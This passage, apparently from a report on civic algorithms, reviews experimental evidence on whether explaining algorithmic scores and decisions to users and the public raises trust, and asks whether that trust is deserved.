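Faithful explanations did not raise stated trust in any of the three systems, and they lowered it for the best one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a system to reason as they do. A statistical model often relies on words a person would not pick, so a faithful explanation can look wrong. A bill-tracking site has the same problem if its model gives weight to the month a bill was introduced.

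Faithful explanations didn't restore users' trust in the least accurate system either. This is reassuring, but participants could easily tell that the system was bad, because they had just judged the same tweets themselves and could see it getting nearly all of them wrong. The librarian can't check a bill forecast in the same way by reading the bill.

Participants' behavior did not match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often participants dropped a correct answer to agree with a wrong label. With the 97% system, they did so in 36% of possible cases when they had a faithful explanation, 17% when they had a nonsensical one and 6% when they had none. The group with no explanation reported the most trust but was the least likely to adopt the system's mistakes. However, this system made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so the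 gap between 36% and 6% is about ten decisions. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioral results ambiguous.

A small follow-up gives little reason to think users will notice an unfaithful explanation. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had 30 people predict students' performance with faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. Stated trust was similar in all three conditions. People made appropriate decisions more often with an explanation than without, but unfaithful explanations helped as much as faithful ones. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

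### Accuracy that people read about and accuracy that they see

Participants in the tweet experiment had to work out each system's accuracy for themselves. Vendors usually state an accuracy figure, and customers may later find that the product does better or worse. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people weigh stated accuracy against the accuracy they observe.

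In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people guessed whether speed daters had wanted to see their partners again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others were given no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases.

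In the first half of the study, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who had read that it was 60% or 70% accurate, or had read no accuracy figure. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching. After people learned how accurate the model had actually been, that share fell to 1.4%.

The other two experiments varied the results people saw. When the model had been right on all of the first 20 cases, people still switched more often if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. When it had been right on only 55%, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. In the last experiment, with 1,042 people, participants followed the model more if it had done better in the first half, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compared the model's results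 with their own and trusted it more if it had done better than they had.

Twenty cases are weak evidence of a model's accuracy, although it is sensible to learn from experience. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of getting no more than 16 of 20 right. Yin and colleagues had measured the stated accuracies on 500 speed daters, so someone who had read that the model was 90% accurate had good reason to keep believing it unless the new cases were of a different kind. Participants knew only that the earlier data set was "large", and nobody gave them a baseline.

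The librarian would learn even less from her own experience. If she follows 20 bills with average odds, there is a 48% chance that none of them passes, in which case a site that always predicted failure would look perfect to her.

### Job applicants with scores that were too low

Explanations might be most valuable when a model is wrong, because they could help people notice the error. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 people who rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants saw a CV and a suitability score they believed came from an algorithm, then gave their own rating from 0 to 100%.

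Six graduate students in psychology had already rated the applicants, and the researchers treated the students' average ratings as the correct scores. Three of the scores shown to participants matched these averages, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five factors, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

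For the wrong scores, the researchers also made the bars in the charts too low. One chart showed an applicant's grade lowering the score sharply, although the grade on the CV was above average. The chart faithfully explained the wrong score, and anyone who compared it with the CV could have found the mistake.

Participants noticed that something was wrong. Their ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average and from the right ones by 15. With the wrong scores, they also reported less trust and more expectation violation, measured by how strongly they disagreed that the algorithm had returned a value they expected.

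People who saw a chart were no more surprised by the wrong scores than people who didn't, and their own ratings stayed closer to those scores. The effect on ratings was small, as the charts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved away from the wrong scores, and Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis. The charts made little difference for the right scores. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation may persuade people simply by being there.

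Expectation violation statistically accounted for the whole effect of wrong scores on stated trust, but for only 43% of their effect on people's ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues think part of the remainder may be anchoring, in which a number pulls people's estimates towards it even if they doubt it. The order of cause and effect is uncertain because participants rated each applicant before they reported whether the score was what they had expected. Some may have called a score unexpected because they had just disagreed with it. The researchers also made expectation violation central to their analysis after registering their plan.

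Hunsicker and colleagues collected the data in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since then. The errors were also large and always in the same direction, so they were easier to notice than most errors in a fraud score would be.

### A readable model against a black box

In the applicant study, people with explanations stayed closer to bad advice. Explanations can also lead people to follow good advice, as a 2020 experiment by Burkart, Robert and Huber, in *Are you sure?*, suggests. They asked 80 people online to predict students' final grades on a scale from 0 to 20. Participants made a first guess, saw a model's prediction and guessed again. The weight they gave the advice was:

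(second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 10, sees advice of 15 and moves to 12 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

One group had a readable model, a linear regression with a chart of the factors that mattered. The other three groups had a random forest. One of them got no explanation, one got the main factors behind the prediction for each student, and one got explained predictions for three typical students.

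| Advice | Model's average error, in points | Weight people gave it | Average error of second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 4.64 | 0.59 | 5.12 |
| Black box, no explanation | 2.90 | 0.42 | 4.51 |
| Black box, this prediction explained | 2.90 | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| Black box, three examples explained | 2.90 | 0.55 | 3.93 |

In the study by Burkart and colleagues, people gave the black box without explanations reliably less weight than the readable model, although the black box was much more accurate. The paper's conclusion that people did not rely more on the readable model is true only when the black box came with explanations. People with the readable model got the worst advice, gave it the most weight and ended with the worst guesses. Each person saw only one model, so they had no way to know that an error of 4.64 points was large.

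Explaining the black box made people's second guesses more accurate because they followed its advice more closely, and that advice was better than their first guesses, which were wrong by more than six points on average. Still, people in all four groups would probably have done better by copying the model. They also rated the four kinds of advice as about equally useful, so their ratings again did not match their behavior.

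This experiment's readable model was clearly weaker than the model it was compared with, but that doesn't show that readable models are worse in general. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, for example, did about as well as COMPAS. The exact weights are also uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

### Five confident mistakes

The snow forecasts in Burgeno's study lost more trust when they were wrong than when they changed. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how long such a loss lasts. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, such as 91%. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and immediately learned the result. The researchers invented the questions and simulated the system, so nobody could know the answers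 in advance.

One group saw answers whose stated confidence was reliable throughout. Another group saw ten answers with reliable confidence, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more with reliable confidence. After the five wrong answers, people in this second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group. Their judgements were right 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the first group.

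Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Winnings from question 19 onwards | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
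| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single mistake did not clearly reduce people's bets. Those who saw five mistakes eventually judged the answers almost as well as those who saw none, but they still bet clearly less on their judgements.

Distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident mistakes were all in one subject, either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other.

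Five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence reduced people's bets less than five confident mistakes did. But they lowered winnings nearly as much, from 5.2 to 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confident mistakes. A vendor that deliberately understates its model's confidence may keep users' trust but still leave them worse off.

Two features of the experiment probably made the loss of trust look worse. In the reliable stretches, every answer with confidence above 55% was right, so people could learn a rule that never failed until the five mistakes. A calibrated system would have prepared them for some errors. Trust also took many questions to recover, but little time, since the whole session lasted less than seven minutes on average. The experiment therefore can't show how a lobbyist would feel about a site six months after a week of wrong predictions.

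A calibrated bill-tracking site will still appear to make mistakes of this kind. If it gives 300 bills a 1% chance of passing, about three should pass, and those three will get more attention than the other 297. Its operators can defend the scores only by showing the results for all 300.

Some mistakes may also damage trust more than they should because they look foolish. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and so concluded too much from an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. If a site lists the wrong sponsor for a bill, readers might stop trusting its forecasts, although a clerical error is poor evidence about the model.

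### When another government's system fails

None of these participants had much at stake. Yin and colleagues paid some people an extra 10 cents for each correct prediction, up to $4, and found that the bonus made no difference to their trust. This suggests that the other participants were not simply careless, but Yin and colleagues warn that much higher stakes might change the result.

The findings apply best to people like the librarian, who are free to use or ignore a score. They apply less well to a caseworker, who may have to answer for ignoring a high score that proves right. They hardly apply to claimants, who cannot choose whether the agency relies on a score. But claimants can often choose whether to apply for a benefit, and news of a failure elsewhere could discourage them.

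*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The studies found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

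They attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all similar. In one version, participants also read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as the rating for a person.

Four of the studies also measured whether people would use a service or trust an agency that employed an algorithm after another algorithm had failed elsewhere, or a person after another person had failed elsewhere.

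| Measure, from 1 to 7 | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Reluctance to apply for aid to poor families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Reluctance to use a consumer protection agency | 4.36 | 3.56 |
| Trust in a police department | 2.52 | 4.02 |

These gaps are too large to blame on the reported failure alone. Longoni and colleagues estimated that the belief that the second algorithm would also fail explained only 24% to 30% of each gap. Much of the rest may reflect a preference for dealing with people. The studies had no group that read about no failure, which would have helped to separate this preference from the effect of the reported failure. The answers were also hypothetical, and a parent who can't pay the rent may apply for a benefit whether a person or an algorithm calculates it.

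Human oversight also removed the gap. When participants read that an algorithm would assist a person who made the final decision, they rated a wrong calculation as no more likely than when a person decided alone. An agency could use this finding to reassure the public without improving its decisions. In the applicant study, participants had the final say over every rating, but the low scores still lowered their ratings.

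Longoni and colleagues treat the spread of distrust from one agency to another as a mistake, because agencies develop their own systems or buy them from various contractors. But agencies can also share a contractor, just as GovTrack and Westlaw both took their forecasts from Skopos Labs. If Kentucky and Arkansas did, a claimant in Kentucky who heard about the failure in Arkansas would be right to worry. Each agency could name its supplier and say whether it uses the model that failed, so that claimants can judge for themselves.

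## Experiments on explaining government algorithms to the public

Supporters of transparency often expect it to build trust as well as help people judge a system for themselves. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* describes an "optimistic view" in public debate that trust will follow automatically once governments make their algorithms transparent. Esther Nieuwenhuizen questioned this view in a doctoral thesis. Other researchers have also tested this view, mostly by asking people to read about a decision or a system and rate it.

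These participants usually know less than the people who judged tweets or job applicants. They have no answer of their own to compare with the algorithm's, so they have little besides the explanation to judge it by.

### A refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud

A government can be transparent about an algorithm by letting outsiders inspect it or by telling the people affected why it produced a result. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) calls these accessibility and explainability and compares their effects on trust. A claimant who learns that the code is open to inspection knows an expert could check the decision, but not why the agency suspects her.

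The experiment used two scenarios. In one, the government turned down a visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the other, an agency suspected someone of welfare fraud, which leaves officials much more discretion. Grimmelikhuijsen expected both kinds of transparency to raise trust in both scenarios, because research on procedural fairness finds that people care about how officials reach a decision as well as what they decide.

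Explaining the algorithm raised trust more than giving access to it did. The explanation also raised trust in the human official who made the decision. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, so an agency can't assume that an explanation that reassures visa applicants will also reassure people suspected of fraud.

*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again raised trust, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion, plausibly because people have more cause to fear an arbitrary decision when no fixed rule settles the case, so a stated reason reassures them more.

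Fang and colleagues found that access mattered too, whereas Grimmelikhuijsen did not. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed for this reason. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because chance alone can make an effect clear in one sample and too faint to detect in another. The countries may also differ, since open code reassures only people who believe that someone competent will inspect it and that the government will respond to what they find. Two experiments in two countries can't separate these possibilities.

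### Reporting online fraud to the Dutch police

The Dutch police have an online tool that advises victims of internet fraud on whether to file a report. Researchers at Utrecht University wanted to know how the police could strengthen citizens' trust in the tool, according to the university's *Increasing trust in the police*. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with a mock version of the tool, both on representative samples.

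Every participant saw the same recommendation and then decided whether to file a report. The first experiment had 717 participants. Reading a process explanation, an outcome explanation or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation than reading no explanation did. In an early account of the experiments, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues call the increase in trust "major" and report little difference between the types of explanation.

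The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested whether it also helps to tell people what they can do to get the result they want. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues call the effect of this advice on trust "limited but real", even though this type of explanation seems the most useful to a victim of fraud.

The researchers suggest that people may be responding to seeing a government try to explain itself, regardless of the explanation's content. If so, an agency could gain trust as easily with a poor explanation as with a good one. The experiments also can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions, because the advice never varied.

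Police officers reacted differently from the public. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a realistic mock predictive policing system on Dutch officers and found that explanations had no effect on the officers' trust. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Caseworkers in Douglas County similarly attributed disagreements with their tool to its weaknesses. A fraud victim who has never reported a crime has no comparable experience to check the advice against, which may be why explanations affect the public's trust more.

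### Letters that refuse a daycare place

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports the largest experiment on the wording of reasons. The experiment included 4,250 people in Germany aged 18 to 69, with quotas for age, gender and education based on the German population. Each participant read descriptions of three cases. In one, an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne asked to move to a reception center in Hamburg, near his sister. In another, a mother applied for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of home. In the third, a student with a degree in business psychology applied for a master's program in psychology.

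Participants then read the authority's letter to the applicant. Half of them saw a letter signed by an official, and half saw one stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also came in five versions, which differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the city refused the place and added the following.

| Version | What the mother read after the refusal |
|---|---|
| No reasons | Nothing further |
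| Empty phrase | The city allocates places under the "applicable regulations" |
| General rule | Allocation depends on capacity at the chosen daycares, so that children get care near home from the date they need it |
| Rule and cause | The general rule, and that the daycares she chose have no free places |
| Rule and counterfactual | The general rule, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered daycares farther away |

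After each letter, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings, so they measured perceived fairness. This is related to trust, but someone can think a refusal is fair and still be unwilling to rely on the system that issued it.

The next table shows how many points each version added to the rating, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

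| Version | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty phrase | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |

Case-specific reasons had by far the largest effect. For automated decisions, adding the cause to the general rule more than doubled the gain. Overall, the effects of causes and counterfactuals did not reliably differ.

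The phrase about applicable regulations contains no information, since a public authority always has to follow them. It still produced about a quarter of the gain from a full causal reason when the decision was automated, and nearly half when an official made it. This supports the suspicion from the police experiments that people give some credit just for being offered an explanation. But the specific reasons did better than the empty phrase, so the presence of an explanation doesn't account for the whole gain.

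The results also varied between cases. In the university case, the general rule added only 0.17 points, while the empty phrase added 0.51. Participants may have disliked the admission rule once they read it, much as readers of Ofqual's method could object to how it treated small classes. In the daycare case, the cause added 1.46 points and the counterfactual 1.06. The counterfactual implied that the mother should have picked other daycares, which may have sounded like blame.

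No algorithm produced the decisions in these letters, so Henning and Langenbach could choose simple reasons, and most people will accept that the daycares are full. A welfare office that explained a fraud score honestly might have to tell a claimant that her claim resembles earlier ones in which it found fraud, or list 30 factors that each moved the score slightly. Either explanation could be harder to accept. Participants were also judging letters to strangers, and someone whose own child has no daycare place may be less impressed by a good reason.

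### General explanations and general assurances

Governments often explain a system to the whole public instead of explaining each decision to the person it affects. The European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act both require some explanation of how algorithmic systems work. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) tested the effects of such explanations through a large survey experiment on nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy.

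Each participant judged six systems from finance, health, public services, employment, online commerce and digital media. Everyone read a neutral description of each system, and some also read a non-technical explanation of how it works. The explanation made people modestly more willing to let the systems make decisions.

Boulu-Reshef and Louafi also estimated that the explanations worked mostly by improving people's attitudes to the systems, and less by changing what people believed about them. This estimate depends on assumptions about what causes what, because the researchers could randomize the explanations but not the attitudes.

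Concerns about privacy remained, which is unsurprising because a process explanation does not remove the reason for them. A person who objects to a welfare office searching her bank records will still object after learning how the model uses them.

Assurances about ethics seem to achieve even less. In *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, Kleizen and colleagues (2023) gave people in Belgium general information about the safeguards around government AI projects, such as human oversight and legal compliance. It had little or no effect on their trust or their support for the projects. Existing trust in government, trust in AI and worries about privacy did predict people's answers. The information described how officials promised to behave but didn't explain how any system reached a result.

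A small American study also found no effect, but it is much weaker evidence. For an undergraduate research paper at Oberlin College, *Digital Contact Tracing*, Draper (2025) surveyed 101 US adults in June 2022 about an app that warns people after close contact with someone infected with COVID-19. Of the participants, 46 read a plain explanation of how the app protects privacy, including that it does not track location, and 55 read only a vague statement that the app existed. About half of each group was told that Google and Apple had released the app, and the rest were told that the federal government had.

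Of the 46 people who read the explanation, 16 (35%) would trust the app, compared with 18 of the 55 others (33%). The proportions who would download it voluntarily were also close, at 46% and 45%.

Draper reports a p-value of 0.92 for the difference in trust and argues that a larger sample would probably not have changed the result. But a high p-value does not show that there is no effect. With groups this small, the figures are consistent with anything from a fall in trust of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 21. Readers may also not have understood the explanation. Only 10 of the 46 people who read it scored above 80% on questions about it, although 39 said that they possibly or definitely understood how the app protected their privacy. In addition, many people had already made up their minds about such apps by the summer of 2022.

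### An admissions algorithm that people understood but did not trust more

These null results may have arisen because participants didn't understand the explanations. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested understanding directly. The researchers told 199 online workers in the United States that a public university used an algorithm to decide admissions to a master's program. The algorithm weighed 15 attributes of each applicant, such as test scores, and assigned one of four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

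A control group saw only a list of the attributes, while four other groups explored the algorithm. Two of these groups could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, and the other two could only browse a fixed set of applicants. In each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

Everyone then took a 12-question test. To stop people from relying on common sense, the researchers hid the names of some attributes and asked what would happen if, for example, "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. They also measured trust on a 7-point scale. The control group averaged 4.63 correct answers and a trust score of 4.46. The table shows how the other groups differed from it. The last column gives the range of true effects on trust consistent with the data, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

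| Display | Extra correct answers | Extra minutes spent | Difference in trust | Plausible range for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, with chart | 2.87 | 7.1 | 0.05 | −0.5 to 0.6 |
| Adjustable, no chart | 2.31 | 5.2 | 0.24 | −0.3 to 0.8 |
| Fixed, with chart | 1.34 | 2.7 | 0.24 | −0.3 to 0.8 |
| Fixed, no chart | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.02 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The best display raised the number of correct answers by more than half, but none of the displays had a detectable effect on trust. Comments from participants suggest this is because people can fully understand the algorithm and still object to its use. One participant accepted that the algorithm was probably reliable because it considered many factors, but was "still uneasy" about a machine making the final decision. Others thought an algorithm would miss exceptional cases, or wanted the chance to make their case to a person.

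This result is only weak evidence against explanation, because each group had about 40 people and the experiment could easily have missed a gain of half a point. In the German study, where each group had more than 400 people, the general rule raised the rated fairness of automated decisions by 0.48 points on a scale of the same length. An effect of that size is within the plausible range for all four displays, so the two results are compatible, although the comparison is rough because the studies used different measures.

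Cheng and colleagues compared better explanations with a basic one, since the control group also knew which attributes the algorithm considered. In the police experiments, too, the gain came from having any explanation, and the type made little difference. If an agency already publishes a list of factors, a more elaborate display may help people understand the system without making them trust it more.

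Some distrust came from the test itself. Several participants said they couldn't fully trust an algorithm with hidden attributes, even though the researchers had explained why the names were missing. Attributes were hidden from every group, so this can't account for differences between the groups, but it may have lowered trust in all of them.

### Ninety studies combined

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an overall effect. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for research from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305 records, and kept 90 studies that met their statistical requirements. They estimated an average correlation of about 0.20 between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it.

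The squared correlation, 0.196² or about 4%, is the share of variation in one quantity that goes with the other. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract, but they call it weak in their results, which is correct by the scale they cite.

The average also hides large differences. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between them, beyond what chance would produce. From the published estimate of how much the true correlations vary (a variance of 0.009, so a standard deviation of about 0.095), most of them should lie in this range:

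0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.01 to 0.38

The correlation between explainability and trust ranges from almost none to fairly strong depending on the setting, so the average is a poor guide to how an explanation will affect trust in any particular welfare office.

A correlation also doesn't show that explaining a system raises trust. If the same people rate how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it, those who like the system will tend to rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", a causal claim that the pooled correlation can't establish. They also searched only the computer science literature, so they will have missed much of the work in public administration journals. Randomized experiments with one well-chosen comparison, such as the German letters, are better evidence of cause than the pooled correlation.

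### The cost of admitting to AI use

An agency has to disclose that it uses an algorithm before it can explain it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less when they learn the person used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that this happened in all 13 of the pair's experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

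Trust fell even when the person disclosing AI use added that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and people who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust through a chain of three judgments. People saw the use of AI as a departure from normal practice, then as a sign of less commitment to the job, and then as making the work less authentic. These judgments make sense for a professor, from whom students expect personal effort, but they may matter less for a tax office, where few people expect a personal touch.

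The experiment with German letters found a similar loss in a government setting. When the letter gave no reasons, participants rated an automated decision 0.58 points less fair than the same decision by an official. When the letter gave reasons specific to the case, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points. In the refugee and university cases, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance.

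Henning and Langenbach's estimates also allow a comparison closer to the choice many agencies face. Suppose an office now sends refusals signed by an official, without reasons, and plans to automate them. The next table shows how each option differs from the office's current practice, in points on the 7-point scale.

| New letter | Change in perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Automated, no reasons | −0.58 |
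| Automated, empty phrase | −0.28 |
| Automated, general rule | −0.10 |
| Automated, rule and cause | 0.64 |
| Official, rule and cause | 0.82 |

An office that automates its decisions and starts giving proper reasons for them could be better off than before, but it would do better still to give the reasons and have an official keep making the decisions.

Ober reports that trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so an agency that keeps quiet to avoid losing trust risks a larger loss. A welfare office that scores thousands of claims has less reason than a professor to hope that nobody finds out, because staff, journalists and courts can all expose the score.

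How much detail to disclose is a separate choice. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested labels on news articles written with the help of AI. A detailed label reduced readers' trust, measured by questionnaire and by subscription rates, but a one-line label did not. Even so, about two thirds of the readers said they preferred the detailed label, and most of those who preferred one line wanted further details on demand.

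Both labels led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed label had the larger effect. A fall in trust can therefore come with more careful reading, which a newsroom might want. A public body could follow these readers' preference by putting a one-sentence explanation in its letter and linking to the full method, although reactions to news articles may not carry over to benefit decisions.

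### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers chose to explain. The strongest result in the German study came from giving reasons for an individual decision, and Henning and Langenbach describe Grimmelikhuijsen's explanation as causal too. General accounts of a system produced modest gains in France, Germany and Italy, and general assurances about ethics produced almost none in Belgium. This ranking makes sense if people want to know whether an authority looked at the individual case. But the studies also differ in country, measure and subject. Among experiments that compared types of explanation directly, the one using German letters supports the ranking, while the police experiments found little difference between process and outcome explanations.

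The effect of an explanation also depends on the outcome of the decision, because a person who has just lost something has more reason to ask why. Kizilcec's process explanation raised trust among learners with disappointing grades but not among the others. LexTech Institute's *Opening the black box* reports consumer experiments in which the effect of transparency depended on whether an AI system had approved or refused a loan. For recommendations, such as a suggested selling price, transparency made people more willing to use the system if the advice had earned them money and less willing if it had lost them money.

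This difference between decisions and advice could matter for civic software. A visa refusal is a decision, and a reason can show the applicant that it was not arbitrary. A bill forecast is closer to advice. Suppose the librarian reads a careful explanation of the 6% score, stays at home and then sees the bill pass. She may think worse of the site than if it had explained nothing, because its reasoning now seems wrong. The price experiments suggest this could happen, but they did not test forecasts expressed as probabilities.

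People's existing opinion of an authority also affects how they judge what it tells them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and note that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in their AI systems. A patient may trust a diagnostic tool because she trusts the hospital. Atf and Lewis describe a case in Vienna where residents helped researchers build a digital platform that showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how it calculated the figures, but they trusted it mainly because researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it.

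An explanation from an authority is unlikely to persuade people who distrust that authority, since they have the same reason to doubt the explanation. This would account for the Belgian result, in which prior trust predicted people's answers and the new information did not change them. But the Belgian result does not show that prior trust causes people to accept explanations, because people who trust the government may be more trusting in general. Testing this would require giving people the same explanation from sources they trust to different degrees. Draper's study varied the source between two technology companies and the federal government, but it was too small to detect anything except a very large effect.

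Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical cases. A participant who spends a minute on a stranger's visa refusal has nothing at stake when judging the explanation. The applicant might read it ten times and find a mistake, or might be too angry to care what it contains. Ofqual published the method it used to lower students' grades in England, but this did not reconcile the students to their lower grades.

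Field evidence is scarce and comes from outside government. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, studied people choosing investments with an algorithm's advice. They conclude that explanations based on a customer's profile are informative but "not a universal lever" for getting people to follow the advice. Acceptance was more closely related to whether people used a phone or a desktop computer and whether they were new to the service, though the researchers could not randomly assign either. A visa applicant also can't ignore a refusal the way an investor can ignore advice.

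Public bodies are well placed to run the missing experiment. A welfare office that sends thousands of refusals a year could randomly assign two or three truthful wordings and compare how many recipients phone for clarification, appeal or apply again. If 10% of recipients now appeal, the office would need about 3,300 letters of each wording to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 8%. It would also need to record appeal outcomes, because a letter that increases acceptance by discouraging people with strong cases from appealing harms those people.

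## Whether the trust an explanation produces is deserved

The usual argument is that agencies should explain civic scores because people distrust a score that comes without reasons, and an explanation makes them trust it more.

It is not always true that unexplained scores lose trust or that explanations restore it. Several experiments on government algorithms found that explanations raised trust, but others found no effect, and seeing how a model works can lower trust. MIT Sloan describes a company whose product allocators trusted an uninterpretable model more than one they could follow. When the model they could follow made a surprising recommendation, they looked for faults in its reasoning, overestimated their ability to find them, and accepted fewer of its suggestions.

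Even if both premises were always true, the conclusion would not follow, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. The argument also needs the premise that explanations make people trust sound models more, and faulty models less or at least no more than before.

### Two agencies with the same explanation

Imagine that welfare offices in two towns, Northfield and Southfield, use models to flag claims for possible fraud. Both send flagged claimants the same letter: "The model compared your claim with past claims that our investigators checked. Your claim resembles those in which they found fraud."

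The letter is true in both towns. In Northfield, investigators find fraud in 60 of every 100 claims the model flags. In Southfield they find it in only 5, because a clerk once recorded hundreds of honest mistakes as fraud and the model learned from those records.

If the letter raises claimants' trust by one point in each town, it has persuaded people without informing them, because Southfield's claimants now trust a model more even though it is nearly always wrong about the people it flags. Anyone surveying trust in either town would conclude that the letter had succeeded.

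Bayes' rule shows why the letter can't help claimants tell the models apart:

odds that the model is sound, after the letter = odds before × (chance that an office with a sound model sends it / chance that an office with a faulty model sends it)

If both kinds of office are certain to send the letter, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

A letter explaining a score could justify more trust if offices with sound models were more likely to send one. Suppose explaining is voluntary, and 80% of offices with sound models do it but only 40% of offices with faulty models do. A claimant who thought the model equally likely to be sound or faulty should then, after receiving an explanation, put the chance that it is sound at 67%. But this evidence disappears once a law requires every office to explain, or once offices with faulty models learn that explanations improve their reputation.

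A letter that listed the factors in each case could reveal more, because the reasons would differ between the two models. A Southfield claimant might learn that the model had flagged her for correcting her own address, and suspect that the model was flawed. This only helps if claimants read the reasons and recognize bad ones.

### Losing a case that AI helped to decide

The effects of misplaced trust are easier to trace in court rulings, because people who do not trust a ruling can appeal. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* describes courts that already use AI, including for sentencing in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia. A German court uses AI to prepare standard text for judgments on airline passengers' claims.

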